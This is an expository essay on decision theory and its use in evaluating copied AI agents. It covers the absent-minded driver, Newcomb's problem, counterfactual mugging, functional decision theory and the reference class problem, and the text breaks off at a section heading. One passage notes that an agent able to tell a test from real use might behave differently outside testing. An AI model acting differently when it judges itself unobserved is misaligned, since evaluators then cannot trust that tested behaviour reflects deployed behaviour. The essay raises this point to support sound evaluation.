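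The figure of 1.6 comes from averaging over exits instead of trips. Out of 900 trips under the plan, 300 end at the first exit, 200 at home and 400 at the motel. They earn 200 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. But the driver sees 1,500 exits, because 600 of the trips reach a second one. Counting each trip's payoff once for every exit seen on it gives 400 × 4 + 800 × 1 = 2,400, or 1.6 per exit. As in Psy-Kosh's problem, the longer runs count more than once.

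The proposed improvement also wrongly keeps the probability of being at the first exit at 3/5, which is correct only for the old plan. If the driver keeps updating that probability and choosing p again, p moves from 2/3 to 1/3, then to 1/2, and eventually settles at 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein identify this as the only plan the driver would never want to revise in this way. It earns about 1.19 per trip, less than the old plan.

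Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no inconsistency. A driver at one exit decides only what to do there, so the driver should hold the action at the other exit fixed at the planned 2/3 chance of continuing. Exiting is then worth (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6, where 2 is the expected payoff after passing the first exit and then following the plan. The two options are worth the same, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), also by Aumann, Hart and Perry, adds that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives.

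Piccione and Rubinstein prove a general version of this result. If a policy has the highest aggregate score, nobody following it can gain by changing one action while all the others stay as planned. The proof weights each possible position by how often it comes up, which gives the driver's first exit a weight of 3/5. Suppose the driver instead gives every trip the same weight and splits it equally between the exits reached on that trip. The first exit then gets 2/3, the expected payoff is 5/3 for continuing and 4/3 for exiting, and the result fails. Testing a change to one action therefore requires frequencies per decision, even though policies should be ranked by payoffs per run.

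The result doesn't work in reverse, because a policy can be poor even when no change to a single decision would improve it, as with "yea" in Psy-Kosh's problem. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the driver problem with three identical exits, where only the third is worth anything. A driver who always takes the first exit gets nothing, and continuing just once wouldn't help, because the driver would then leave at the second. If the third exit is worth 6, continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit would get the driver 8/9 on average.

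In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein tell their critics they are still not convinced that the driver controls only his present action. They ask why someone should treat a change of mind as a one-off when the identical situation may come up again. Their question has some force for AI agents, since two copies with the same model, instructions and input follow the same policy. But what the evaluator can change matters more than the driver's psychology. A supervisor who overrides one action doesn't change the other copies, so the single-change test applies. An engineer who edits the instructions changes every copy, and so needs the score per run.

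An engineer may also be able to tell the copies apart. One of the critics, Gilboa, treats the driver as two agents who are equally likely to reach the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein object that one of these agents could always exit while the other always continues, which a single driver can't do. This strategy scores 0 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 2. They count this option as a flaw in a model of one driver, but it would be useful to anyone running two copies. Labelling the copies "A" and "B" raises the best possible score from 4/3 to 2, even though the labels give no information about which exit is which.

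### Planning in advance or updating on arrival

On *updateless* views, an agent should always act on the policy that was best before it observed anything. Such an agent says "nay" in Psy-Kosh's problem and continues with probability 2/3 on the highway. The observation still determines which part of the policy applies, but the agent doesn't use it to reweight the possible runs.

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* gives similar results without assigning probabilities to an agent being one copy or another. It uses the probabilities an outsider would give, such as 50% for a fair coin, together with the agents' goals and how their decisions are related. He calls a restriction on the agents' joint decisions a *linking*, which is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. For two identical copies, "we will both choose the same" is self-confirming, but "we will choose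 differently" is not. An agent following the theory looks for self-confirming linkings with others that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given those linkings.

Copies can treat their decisions as linked even if they aren't identical. In one of Armstrong's examples, each copy has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value. They can still treat their decisions as linked when the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. Between those prices, assuming that they'll decide alike no longer leads them to do so. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different interests should divide their gains, and how to handle decisions that are probably but not certainly linked. Both problems could arise among agents that share a model but work for different customers.

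The main objection to combining updating with evidential decision theory is that the combination can guarantee a loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* restates the philosopher Briggs's pair of bets on Sleeping Beauty's coin. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins slightly more than $15 after heads and loses slightly less than $15 after tails. At each awakening, she can take another bet that loses slightly less than $20 after heads and wins slightly more than $5 after tails. If she takes every bet, she loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

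The Sunday bet is slightly favourable. If Beauty gives tails a probability of 2/3 at an awakening, and expects to take the same bet at any other awakening, she sees a two-thirds chance of winning about $10 and a one-third chance of losing about $20. The small extras make this bet favourable too, so she takes it. This is the double counting that led to a price of £0.80 for the coupon. She would have refused if she had kept the probability at 1/2 or counted only the bet in front of her.

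Defenders of updating reply that an updating agent can avoid the loss if it can plan ahead. On Sunday, Beauty has nothing to update on, and she would commit to taking only the first bet. If she had no chance to commit, they argue, she should act on what she now believes, because the run in which the coin fell the other way doesn't exist. They also find it odd for someone's beliefs about a coin to depend on their theory of choice, or on whether they care about their copies. And they note that refusing to update guarantees the best plan only if copies act alike exactly when they have the same evidence, and each cares equally about what the others receive.

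This defence has some appeal for an agent that wakes up mid-run without a plan. But an evaluator choosing which agent to deploy is in Beauty's position on Sunday, where the defence recommends the best policy. Both sides in the driver dispute also agree on this. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", even though they can't explain away the driver's temptation to abandon it.

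### Why AI agents count as forgetful

Making several decisions in one run doesn't by itself cause these conflicts. Piccione and Rubinstein note that, with perfect recall, a policy is optimal exactly when nobody following it would want to revise it. Software can store all its inputs, so AI agents might seem safe from the problem.

Tewolde and colleagues argue that designers often have reasons to make an AI agent forget. For example, a driving assistant may have to judge how skilled a driver is without being allowed to store information about that person. A team with limited communication behaves like one forgetful agent, because one member doesn't know what another has just seen. So does a system spread over several machines, if one part must act before it receives data from another. Copies of one agent are in the same position when each lacks information the others have.

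They prefer the aggregate score to the conditional one for AI agents and teams, because they think an agent or team should care about its effect on the overall result. Under the aggregate score, a mistake in a rare situation counts for little. Earlier economists used the conditional score, which may suit people who care about what happens to their present selves. Scoring from the start of the run also avoids the technical problem of specifying the agent's beliefs about where it is in situations that its policy never reaches.

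Choosing the best policy from the start can be hard. For a single agent with imperfect recall, deciding whether any policy reaches a given score is NP-complete even approximately, so researchers believe no fast general method exists. There is a fast method for finding, to moderate precision, a policy that no one-off change improves. Developers may therefore end up with a policy of this second kind, which Tewolde and colleagues warn can be arbitrarily bad. In their example, two choices score 2 if both are right, 1 if both are left and less if they differ. An agent that expects to go left at one point does best to go left at the other, and would still do so if the score for going right twice were a million.

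### What to log for a copied agent

The evaluator first has to decide where a run begins and ends. Decisions that share a payoff belong in the same run, even if different copies make them on different machines. Nine copies voting on whether to suspend a supplier make nine decisions in one run, while nine copies handling unrelated refunds are in nine separate runs. A run may also include a simulation, if someone uses a copy's behaviour there to decide what the real agent will face.

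Payoffs should go in a separate table from decisions. A refund cost belongs to the decision that caused it, while the cost of wrongly suspending a supplier belongs to the whole run and should appear once. A single table with one row per decision will repeat the run's payoff on every row, and an analyst who averages that column will make the $910 mistake.

For each decision, the log should record the run, the copy, the action it took, and everything it could see, including any memory passed on from earlier decisions and any label that distinguishes it from the other copies. Without these details, nobody can tell whether two decisions came from the same observation, or whether a better policy could have treated them differently. The log should also include copies that the operator started but never asked to decide. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the coin is fair and each person is a decider in only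 half the runs, but a log of deciders alone contains nine tails decisions for every heads decision.

Evaluators also need to record the randomness settings. The driver's best plan assumes a fresh random draw at each exit. If the software fixes the random seed or reuses a stored answer, the driver takes the same action at both exits, reaching the motel two thirds of the time and the disastrous area otherwise. The average payoff falls from 4/3 to 2/3. An evaluator who tests copies with fresh draws and deploys them with stored answers has tested a different policy from the one deployed.

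To compare policies, the evaluator should add up all the payoffs in each run and average over runs. Dividing by the number of decisions is safe only if every policy makes the same number of decisions on average. On the highway, a driver who continues more often also sees more exits. The plan with the highest payoff per exit seen is to continue with probability about 0.53, which earns about 1.28 per trip instead of the best plan's 1.33. Similarly, an agent can look better on errors per step merely because it takes more harmless steps.

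To study one choice, the evaluator can replay a run with one copy's action changed and the other copies' actions fixed, sampling situations as often as they occur in use. A second replay should change the action of every copy that had the same observation. In Psy-Kosh's problem, starting from "yea", "nay" looks terrible in the first test, but the second shows that it raises an extra $150 per run. The evaluator should report the number of runs as well as the number of decisions with every result, because if copies tend to fail together, a thousand decisions from ten runs are much weaker evidence than a thousand from separate runs.

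## When the situation depends on a prediction of the agent's choice

Anyone who can predict an agent's choice can change the situations it faces, as fraudsters can once they learn how it behaves. Decision theorists have argued about such cases since 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box and an opaque box, and can take both or only the opaque one. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

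Suppose 100 people take one box, 100 take both, and the predictor is wrong about one person in each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers whether the box is full or empty. But one-boxers average $979,000 more overall, because nearly all of them find a full box. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

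Evidential and causal expected value were equal at the refund desk, but they differ here. Taking one box is strong evidence that it contains the $1,000,000, so the evidential expected value is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and evidential decision theory recommends one box. Causal decision theory recommends both, because the choice can't change what the box contains. If the box is full with probability q, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

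The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for one-boxers to end up richer on average. If she is right with probability r, one-boxers average r × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The first amount is larger whenever r is above 50.05%.

### Whether the rich chose better

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Lewis named this argument in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He was a two-boxer, and thought that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to get the million, whether or not it was there. Ahmed and Price defend the argument in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2011). They reason that everyone can see one-boxing earns more on average, so causal decision theory commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

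Two-boxers reply that the averages compare people who had different amounts available to them. Nearly every one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while nearly every two-boxer chose between nothing and $1,000. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz compares the argument from averages to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes a variant in which an observer puts the million in the box for people with blue eyes. Blue takes one box every month, and Green, whose eyes are green, takes both. Blue gets far richer, but only because of eye colour, and gives up $1,000 a month by not taking both. Wells thinks one-boxers in the original problem are in Blue's position. If the predictor uses a brain scan, they are rich because of a feature of their brains that she chose to reward.

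One-boxers think it matters that people can choose how many boxes to take but not their eye colour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the predictor rewards everybody who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. Evidential decision theory also treats the two cases differently. In Wells's variant it recommends taking both boxes, because someone who already knows their eye colour learns nothing about the opaque box from their own choice.

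Schwarz traces the disagreement to which people count as facing the same choice. Causal decision theorists compare people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box. Ahmed compares people with the same information. Other theorists compare everyone who faces the same general kind of problem, even if some of them see a full box and others an empty one. Schwarz prefers the causal grouping but admits that nobody can defend a grouping without assuming the theory it is meant to support.

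Schwarz also says everyone agrees that someone who can choose, before the prediction, how they will reason should become a one-boxer. An evaluator who selects an agent before other people predict its behaviour has this choice, and can make it without deciding what is rational once the boxes have been filled.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) dismisses the argument from riches, but also gives an example in which it counts against evidential decision theory. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor "you will win" or "you will lose". The table covers 100 games.

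| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90 games, +$1 each | 10 games, −$2 each | +$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10 games, +$2 each | 90 games, −$1 each | −$0.70 |

After either announcement, the Red Sox bet pays $1 more, so an evidential decision theorist always bets on the Red Sox and steadily loses money. Evidential decision theorists pointed to the overall average in Newcomb's problem, but here that average counts against them.

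Causal decision theorists group the games by who wins, since no bet affects that. If the Yankees win, betting on them is $2 better. If the Red Sox win, betting on them is $4 better. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning, so betting on them is better by 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $4 = $1.40 on average, which is also the difference between the two averages.

Ahmed and Price object that the example averages over the wrong population of acts. As Schwarz reports it, Ahmed's view is that what is foreseeable depends on the bettor's evidence, so someone who has heard "you will win" should be compared only with others who have heard it. Among them, the Red Sox bettors do better. Schwarz replies that this standard scores each choice by its evidential expected value, so evidential decision theory can't fail the test.

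Ahmed and Price also call the example subtly incoherent. One difficulty is that a perfect predictor can't make announcements to every possible bettor. If someone bets on the Yankees after hearing "you will win" and on the Red Sox after hearing "you will lose", both announcements would be false whenever the Red Sox are about to win. Even someone whose policy is to bet on the Yankees can infer from "you will lose" that the Red Sox will win, and would profit by switching if the predictor could be wrong. The +$0.70 is therefore the average for someone who sticks to the policy whatever they hear. An evaluator who tells agents a forecast about themselves should check that it can still come true once they have heard it.

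### Equal opportunities

Wells accepts that riches can be evidence of good choices if everyone gets the same opportunities, and designed a game to meet that condition. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying seems pointless, but a predictor has added a light that depends on both the box and her forecast:

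- The light is on if the box holds the cheque and she expects the player to take it for free.
- It is off if the box holds the bill and she expects the player to pay.
- In the other two cases, she tosses a coin to set the light.

Players can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the player pays for the box, the predictor expected it, and the light would then be on only if the box held the cheque. Paying is therefore conclusive evidence of a $3,000 gain. Taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the bill, for an average gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, paying means an average loss of about $3,667, and taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000. An evidential decision theorist who looks at the light will therefore pay in both cases, and lose $2,000 on average.

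If she foresees this, she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist ignores the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both players the same boxes equally often.

The evidential decision theorist would also gain $1,000 if she could bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells answers that causal decision theorists can't bind themselves in this game either, and still do better. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports that Ahmed objected that the players' situations differ from the start, because each knows which theory they will follow later. Weatherson points out that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different expectations about what they will find, so the objection would defeat the original argument from riches too.

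### Money received and money earned

In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe looks for a fair way to compare her winnings with those of Erica, a one-boxer. She first asks whether someone would have done better by switching, with the predictions unchanged. This test works in Newcomb's problem but fails in a game with two doors. A predictor who is 80% reliable hides $100 behind the door she expects the player not to choose. Players average $20 whichever door they open, and the other door would have averaged $80, so both choices are irrational by Chloe's test.

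Chloe ends up separating the money the world gives people from the money their choices add. If K stands for the facts outside the player's control, and V(A, K) is what action A pays given those facts, the amount that A adds is

Σ P(K | A) × [V(A, K) − V(the alternative, K)]

The sum runs over the possible facts. Two-boxing adds $1,000, while one-boxing subtracts $1,000. Choosing either door subtracts $60, so both choices are acceptable. Chloe compares Erica to an heir with a large fortune but poor investments.

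Erica objects with a game of two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X average $10 and would have had $20 from Y, so their choice costs them $10. People who take Y get $20 but would have averaged $90 from X, so their choice costs them $70. Chloe's rule therefore favours X, although people who take X average half as much money as people who take Y.

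For a company choosing which agent to install, the agent that takes Y is clearly better. Chloe instead measures what would happen if someone overrode one choice after the predictor had filled the envelopes. Changing Y to X at that point would gain $70 on average.

### What one answer gives away

Weatherson tests the argument from riches with another game. A player sees how a fair coin lands and says "up" or "down". A demon, who has predicted the player's strategy but can't see the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player's payoffs are as follows.

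| Coin and answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" after heads, but an evidential decision theorist says "down" after tails. The demon will have predicted this and will guess tails, so the payoff is 44. If the agent said "up" after tails, the demon would have expected "up" both times and would guess at random, for an average payoff of 34.

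But a player who says "down" only after tails also reveals the coin after heads. After heads she gets 40, while a player who always says "up" has an even chance of 40 or 400. The evidential decision theorist averages 42 over the whole game. A follower of Gallow's theory always says "up", because after tails "up" adds 12 and "down" adds 4, and she averages 127.

The ranking depends on the payoff of 400. If it falls below 60, the evidential decision theorist becomes the richer player, even though the two players act differently only after tails, where nothing has changed. Weatherson concludes that evidential decision theorists can't consistently appeal to riches, and suspects the same of every theory on which agents consider only what is still possible. He doesn't extend the criticism to theories on which agents choose a whole policy in advance. The aggregate score includes the 400, so the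 strategy that earns more always scores higher.

A company's agent can lose money in this way when it negotiates. If it asks for late payment terms only when its client is short of cash, suppliers who know the policy learn about the client's finances both when it asks and when it doesn't. Scoring each request separately leaves out the resulting loss.

### Paying for a coin toss that went the other way

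A prediction can also make the payoff in one situation depend on what the agent would do in another situation that never arises. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes an honest and reliable predictor, Omega, that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails.

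| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Agent that would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once Omega has asked for the money, an agent that pays loses $100 and gets nothing in return. According to *Counterfactual mugging*, a page on the forum LessWrong, the agent should refuse under causal and evidential decision theory but pay under updateless decision theory.

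People's intuitions depend on how often they imagine the game taking place. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argues that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of life. A company that runs thousands of copies of an agent is in that position. About half the copies meet Omega after the coin lands heads, so both the winnings and the losses actually occur. A log of decisions alone would show only the losses, because the copies that receive $10,000 never make a choice.

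### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* is a general theory that favours paying in such cases. An agent following it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output with the best results. If a predictor has an accurate model of the agent, the output affects both the prediction and the action. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy.

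Functional decision theory differs from both causal and evidential decision theory when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The predictor now puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing that both boxes are full. An agent following either of the other theories takes both boxes when it sees the million, while one following functional decision theory leaves the $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent that takes the $1,000 only when the other box is empty averages $990,010, compared with $11,000 for an agent that always takes both boxes. The averages differ because the policy changes how often the agent sees the million.

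Many people find it absurd to leave $1,000 in plain sight. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with the case of a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will actually pay her $1,000 once they reach town. Many people think he should pay, even though he is already safe by then. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure, so intuitions that differ between them deserve little trust.

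Following the evidence within a group can also be expensive. In another of their examples, an honest predictor knows whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. She sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 in two cases: the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner will refuse. Suppose one house in ten has termites.

| | Owners who get the letter | Average loss among them | Average loss among all owners |
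|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 90%, none with termites | $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Would refuse | 10%, all with termites | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

Evidential decision theorists pay, because the people who get the letter and pay have no termites. But paying has no effect on termites. It only changes which owners get the letter, and owners who pay lose $900 more on average than those who refuse. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse.

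Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no "fair" problem in which their theory loses to a rival. They call a problem fair, roughly, if its outcome depends only on what agents do in it, and not on the theory that led them to do it. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. For instance, someone could punish everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular agent, and that agent would always lose. They also lack a satisfactory account of how to reason about a function producing an output it doesn't actually produce. Weatherson thinks theories of this kind have trouble when a usually reliable predictor has plainly made a mistake.

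To score candidate agents, an evaluator can run each one, let the other parties respond to it, and compare the totals. This doesn't require a complete theory of rational choice, but the evaluator still has to know how those parties respond, which in these puzzles the author states.

### Could the agent be the prediction?

Even a causal decision theorist may have reason to take one box. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. If it is the original, taking one box forgoes $1,000. If the two cases are equally likely, taking one box is better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500.

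Cooper and colleagues ask when this idea leads to the best advance policy. They consider predictors, twins and other parties whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, and assume only that this dependence is smooth (differentiable). They prove that causal decision theory then permits the best advance policy, if the agent has suitable beliefs. The agent acts as if it might be one of the other parties, and gives more weight to those that respond more strongly to its policy.

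"Permits" means that the policy passes a version of the single-change test used for the absent-minded driver. Bad policies can also pass this test. Cooper and colleagues show that a policy passes exactly when shifting a little probability towards any action would not, to first order, raise the aggregate score.

In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to cooperate or to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

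F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea's expected payoff is 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p), and three policies pass the test.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

The highest possible payoff is at 0.88 and the lowest is at 0.36. Causal decision theory therefore permits both the best policy and the worst, so the agent still needs the aggregate score to tell them apart.

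The positive result can fail if a tiny change in policy causes a jump in someone else's behaviour. For example, a predictor might fill the box only for agents that are certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with such jumps, causal decision theory doesn't permit the best policy under any reasonable beliefs. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent takes seriously the chance of being any exact copy that may exist, and rules out being anywhere it can never be. They also show that they need to assume each party makes a fresh random draw for each decision.

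If the twins can see a difference between them, such as the colour of their shoes, each can tell which twin she is, and a causal decision theorist may no longer think that her choice could be her twin's. Cooper and colleagues address this by letting an agent give weight to being someone who sees something different. An AI agent that can tell a test from real use is in a similar position to these twins, so an evaluator shouldn't count on it to behave well in real use merely because it might have been in a simulation.

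### When others can predict, test or copy the agent

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face such problems often, because programs are easier to copy than people and often easier to predict. Suppose 100 customers a month at the refund desk would threaten a damaging public complaint if they expected the agent to give in. Each customer first tests a copy of the agent and correctly predicts its choice 90% of the time. Giving in to a threat costs $50, and refusing costs $200 because the customer then carries it out.

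| | Threats | Cost per threat | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that gives in | 90 | $50 | $4,500 |
| Agent that refuses | 10 | $200 | $2,000 |

If the evaluator replays the 90 threats that the first agent received, refusing appears to cost $18,000. The replay keeps the customers' predictions fixed, just as causal decision theorists keep the contents of the boxes fixed. To compare agents for long-term use, the evaluator has to let customers try out each agent and then count the threats that agent receives.

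The evaluator must first decide whether the predictions will change to reflect the new policy, and how soon. Cooper and colleagues note that if a predictor reads someone's genes at birth, that person's later commitments can't affect the prediction. Similarly, if customers tested last year's agent, installing a firmer one won't reduce threats until they test again. Until then, the evaluator should keep the number of threats fixed.

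The evaluator also has to decide whether customers are responding to the agent at all. Yudkowsky and Soares use an imaginary lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Smokers die more often, but giving up smoking wouldn't save them. Similarly, shops with firm agents may receive fewer threats only because their customers are more polite. The evaluator can find out by assigning firm and lenient agents to similar shops at random.

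Customers may also respond to something other than the agent's choices, such as its maker's name. The agent is then like someone with blue eyes in Wells's variant. A buyer should still count the savings if they will last, but engineers shouldn't treat them as evidence of good decisions. Reporting the number of threats separately from the cost per threat helps both the buyer and the engineers.

The evaluator also has to decide what can change. A supervisor who secretly overrides one refusal saves $150, because the threat has already arrived. If supervisors do this regularly and customers find out, the overrides become part of the policy that customers predict, so the evaluator should test the agent and its supervisors together.

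Finally, the result depends on how accurately others predict the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers earn more on average even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. At this refund desk, refusing is cheaper only if customers judge the agent correctly more than 80% of the time. At 70%, refusing costs $6,000 a month and giving in costs $3,500.

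## How finely to group the cases

So far the refund desk's requests have come in two groups, flagged and unflagged. A real file also includes the price, the product, the payment method and the customer's history, and an evaluator could group requests by any of these. Earlier, the same refusal looked right among all flagged requests but wrong among flagged requests from customers of ten years or more, and grouping by another detail might reverse the verdict again.

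### One man at a rodeo

Of the 1,000 people at a rodeo, 20 paid for a ticket. Ten of the 1,000 are scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. How likely is it that he paid?

| Alfred's class | People | Paid | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Scouts | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 67% |

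Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a version with 10 payers instead of 20. Nine of the 10 are scouts and two are Canadian, so at least one must be both. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so he must have paid. With 20 payers, the figures don't determine whether he paid.

Roth and Tolbert define the problem by its hardest form, in which a case belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other. For a Canadian scout, the rule "use the smaller class" doesn't help, because the classes of Canadians and scouts only partly overlap.

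An AI agent's pass rate can vary widely with the type of task. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, includes an English set on which an automated judge passed 54 of 97 search runs, 29 of 94 execution runs, 19 of 95 runs on ambiguous requests and none of 83 runs on adaptability. The overall rate is 28%. For a new task that combines a search with an ambiguous request, an evaluator could quote the search rate of 56%, the ambiguous-request rate of 20% or the overall rate.

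### Rules for picking a class

The logician John Venn raised the problem in 1866. Every person or event has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and we can't tell from the frequencies alone which class to use.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". This excludes the class that contains only Alfred, since nobody has data on it. But the rule doesn't specify how much data is enough, and three Canadians may be too few. It also doesn't settle which of two overlapping classes to use. Reichenbach advised collecting data on the overlap, which is impossible if Alfred is the only person in it.

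Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, adds that a class should be narrowed only by relevant attributes. For example, splitting flagged requests into odd and even order numbers leaves each class with half the data and no new information.

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, wanted a *homogeneous* class, meaning one where no further division changes the rate. This solves Alfred's problem, because learning that a member of the class is Canadian wouldn't change the rate. But nobody can check the condition, because it covers every possible division and, as Roth and Tolbert point out, a finite amount of data can't verify that. In any list of 100 flagged requests, some rule about order numbers will separate the fraudulent ones from the honest ones by chance.

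Franklin proposes using the class of cases that share all the relevant features. A feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome and helps predict it beyond what the other features do. Checking features one at a time can miss some, because two may matter only together. Suppose a refund agent fails exactly when the customer and the shop's rulebook use different languages. If English and Spanish are equally common among both customers and rulebooks, neither the customer's language nor the rulebook's predicts failure alone, but together they predict it perfectly.

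The class of cases that share every relevant feature with the case at hand may be small or empty. In one of Franklin's examples, a camera shows 18 of 20 cars running a red light. The rate is 90%, but with so few cars a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If the class is empty, the evaluator has only the wider classes, which may conflict. Franklin repeats an old example in which Jones is a Texan philosopher, and 99% of Texans but only 1% of philosophers are millionaires. Franklin calls the problem unsolved when there is no data on Texan philosophers.

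### Letting the data choose

Lawyers have a practical interest in the choice of reference class. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and must show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defence points out that she smokes. A class defined by every known fact about her would contain only her.

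Cheng's solution is to treat the choice as one of *model selection*, the statistical problem of deciding how complicated a formula to fit to some data. A very narrow class resembles an overfitted curve, which follows random noise, and a very broad class resembles a straight line drawn through data that bend. Statisticians have criteria that balance fit against complexity. A common one is Akaike's:

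AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates to estimate, and L is the probability of the observed results under the best-fitting rates. Lower values are better. Suppose a refund agent fails 14 of 80 test cases.

| Grouping | Failures | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 14 of 80 | 76.2 |
| Flag or no flag | 10 of 40 and 4 of 40 | 75.0 |
| Odd or even order number | 6 of 40 and 8 of 40 | 77.8 |

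The criterion favours splitting by flag and rejects splitting by order number, as common sense would.

Cheng admits that the method only ranks the classes somebody proposes. Nobody knows how to find the best possible class, but a court only has to decide which side's class is better. Franklin thinks the approach is workable but not the only respectable one, because some statisticians ignore complexity and instead require that similar cases get similar predictions.

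An evaluator who can propose any number of groups can go wrong more easily than a court with two parties. In large samples, AIC accepts a split on an irrelevant feature about 16% of the time, so someone who tries 20 irrelevant features should expect about three to pass. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues more generally that criteria like AIC can't correct overfitting that results when people design models after seeing the data, or try many models without a positive reason for each.

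### Calling the number a belief

*The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) argues that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. It responds to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors treat a patient's risk as a *credence*, a degree of belief about that patient. If 3% of a population have heart attacks, and a patient from that population is a diabetic and an athlete, the doctor must still decide how those facts should affect the credence.

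Devanesan draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that every account of probability informative enough to be useful faces some version of the reference class problem. An account that requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other would let someone give a 99% chance to the sun exploding tomorrow, and such probabilities would be useless as a guide to action. If the account also requires beliefs to fit the evidence, it has to specify which evidence counts, and the reference class problem returns.

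An evaluator can't avoid choosing how to group the cases by training a model to predict failures. According to Roth and Tolbert, such a model in effect finds groupings automatically, and equally accurate neural networks often give different predictions for the same case.

### Cox's two instruments

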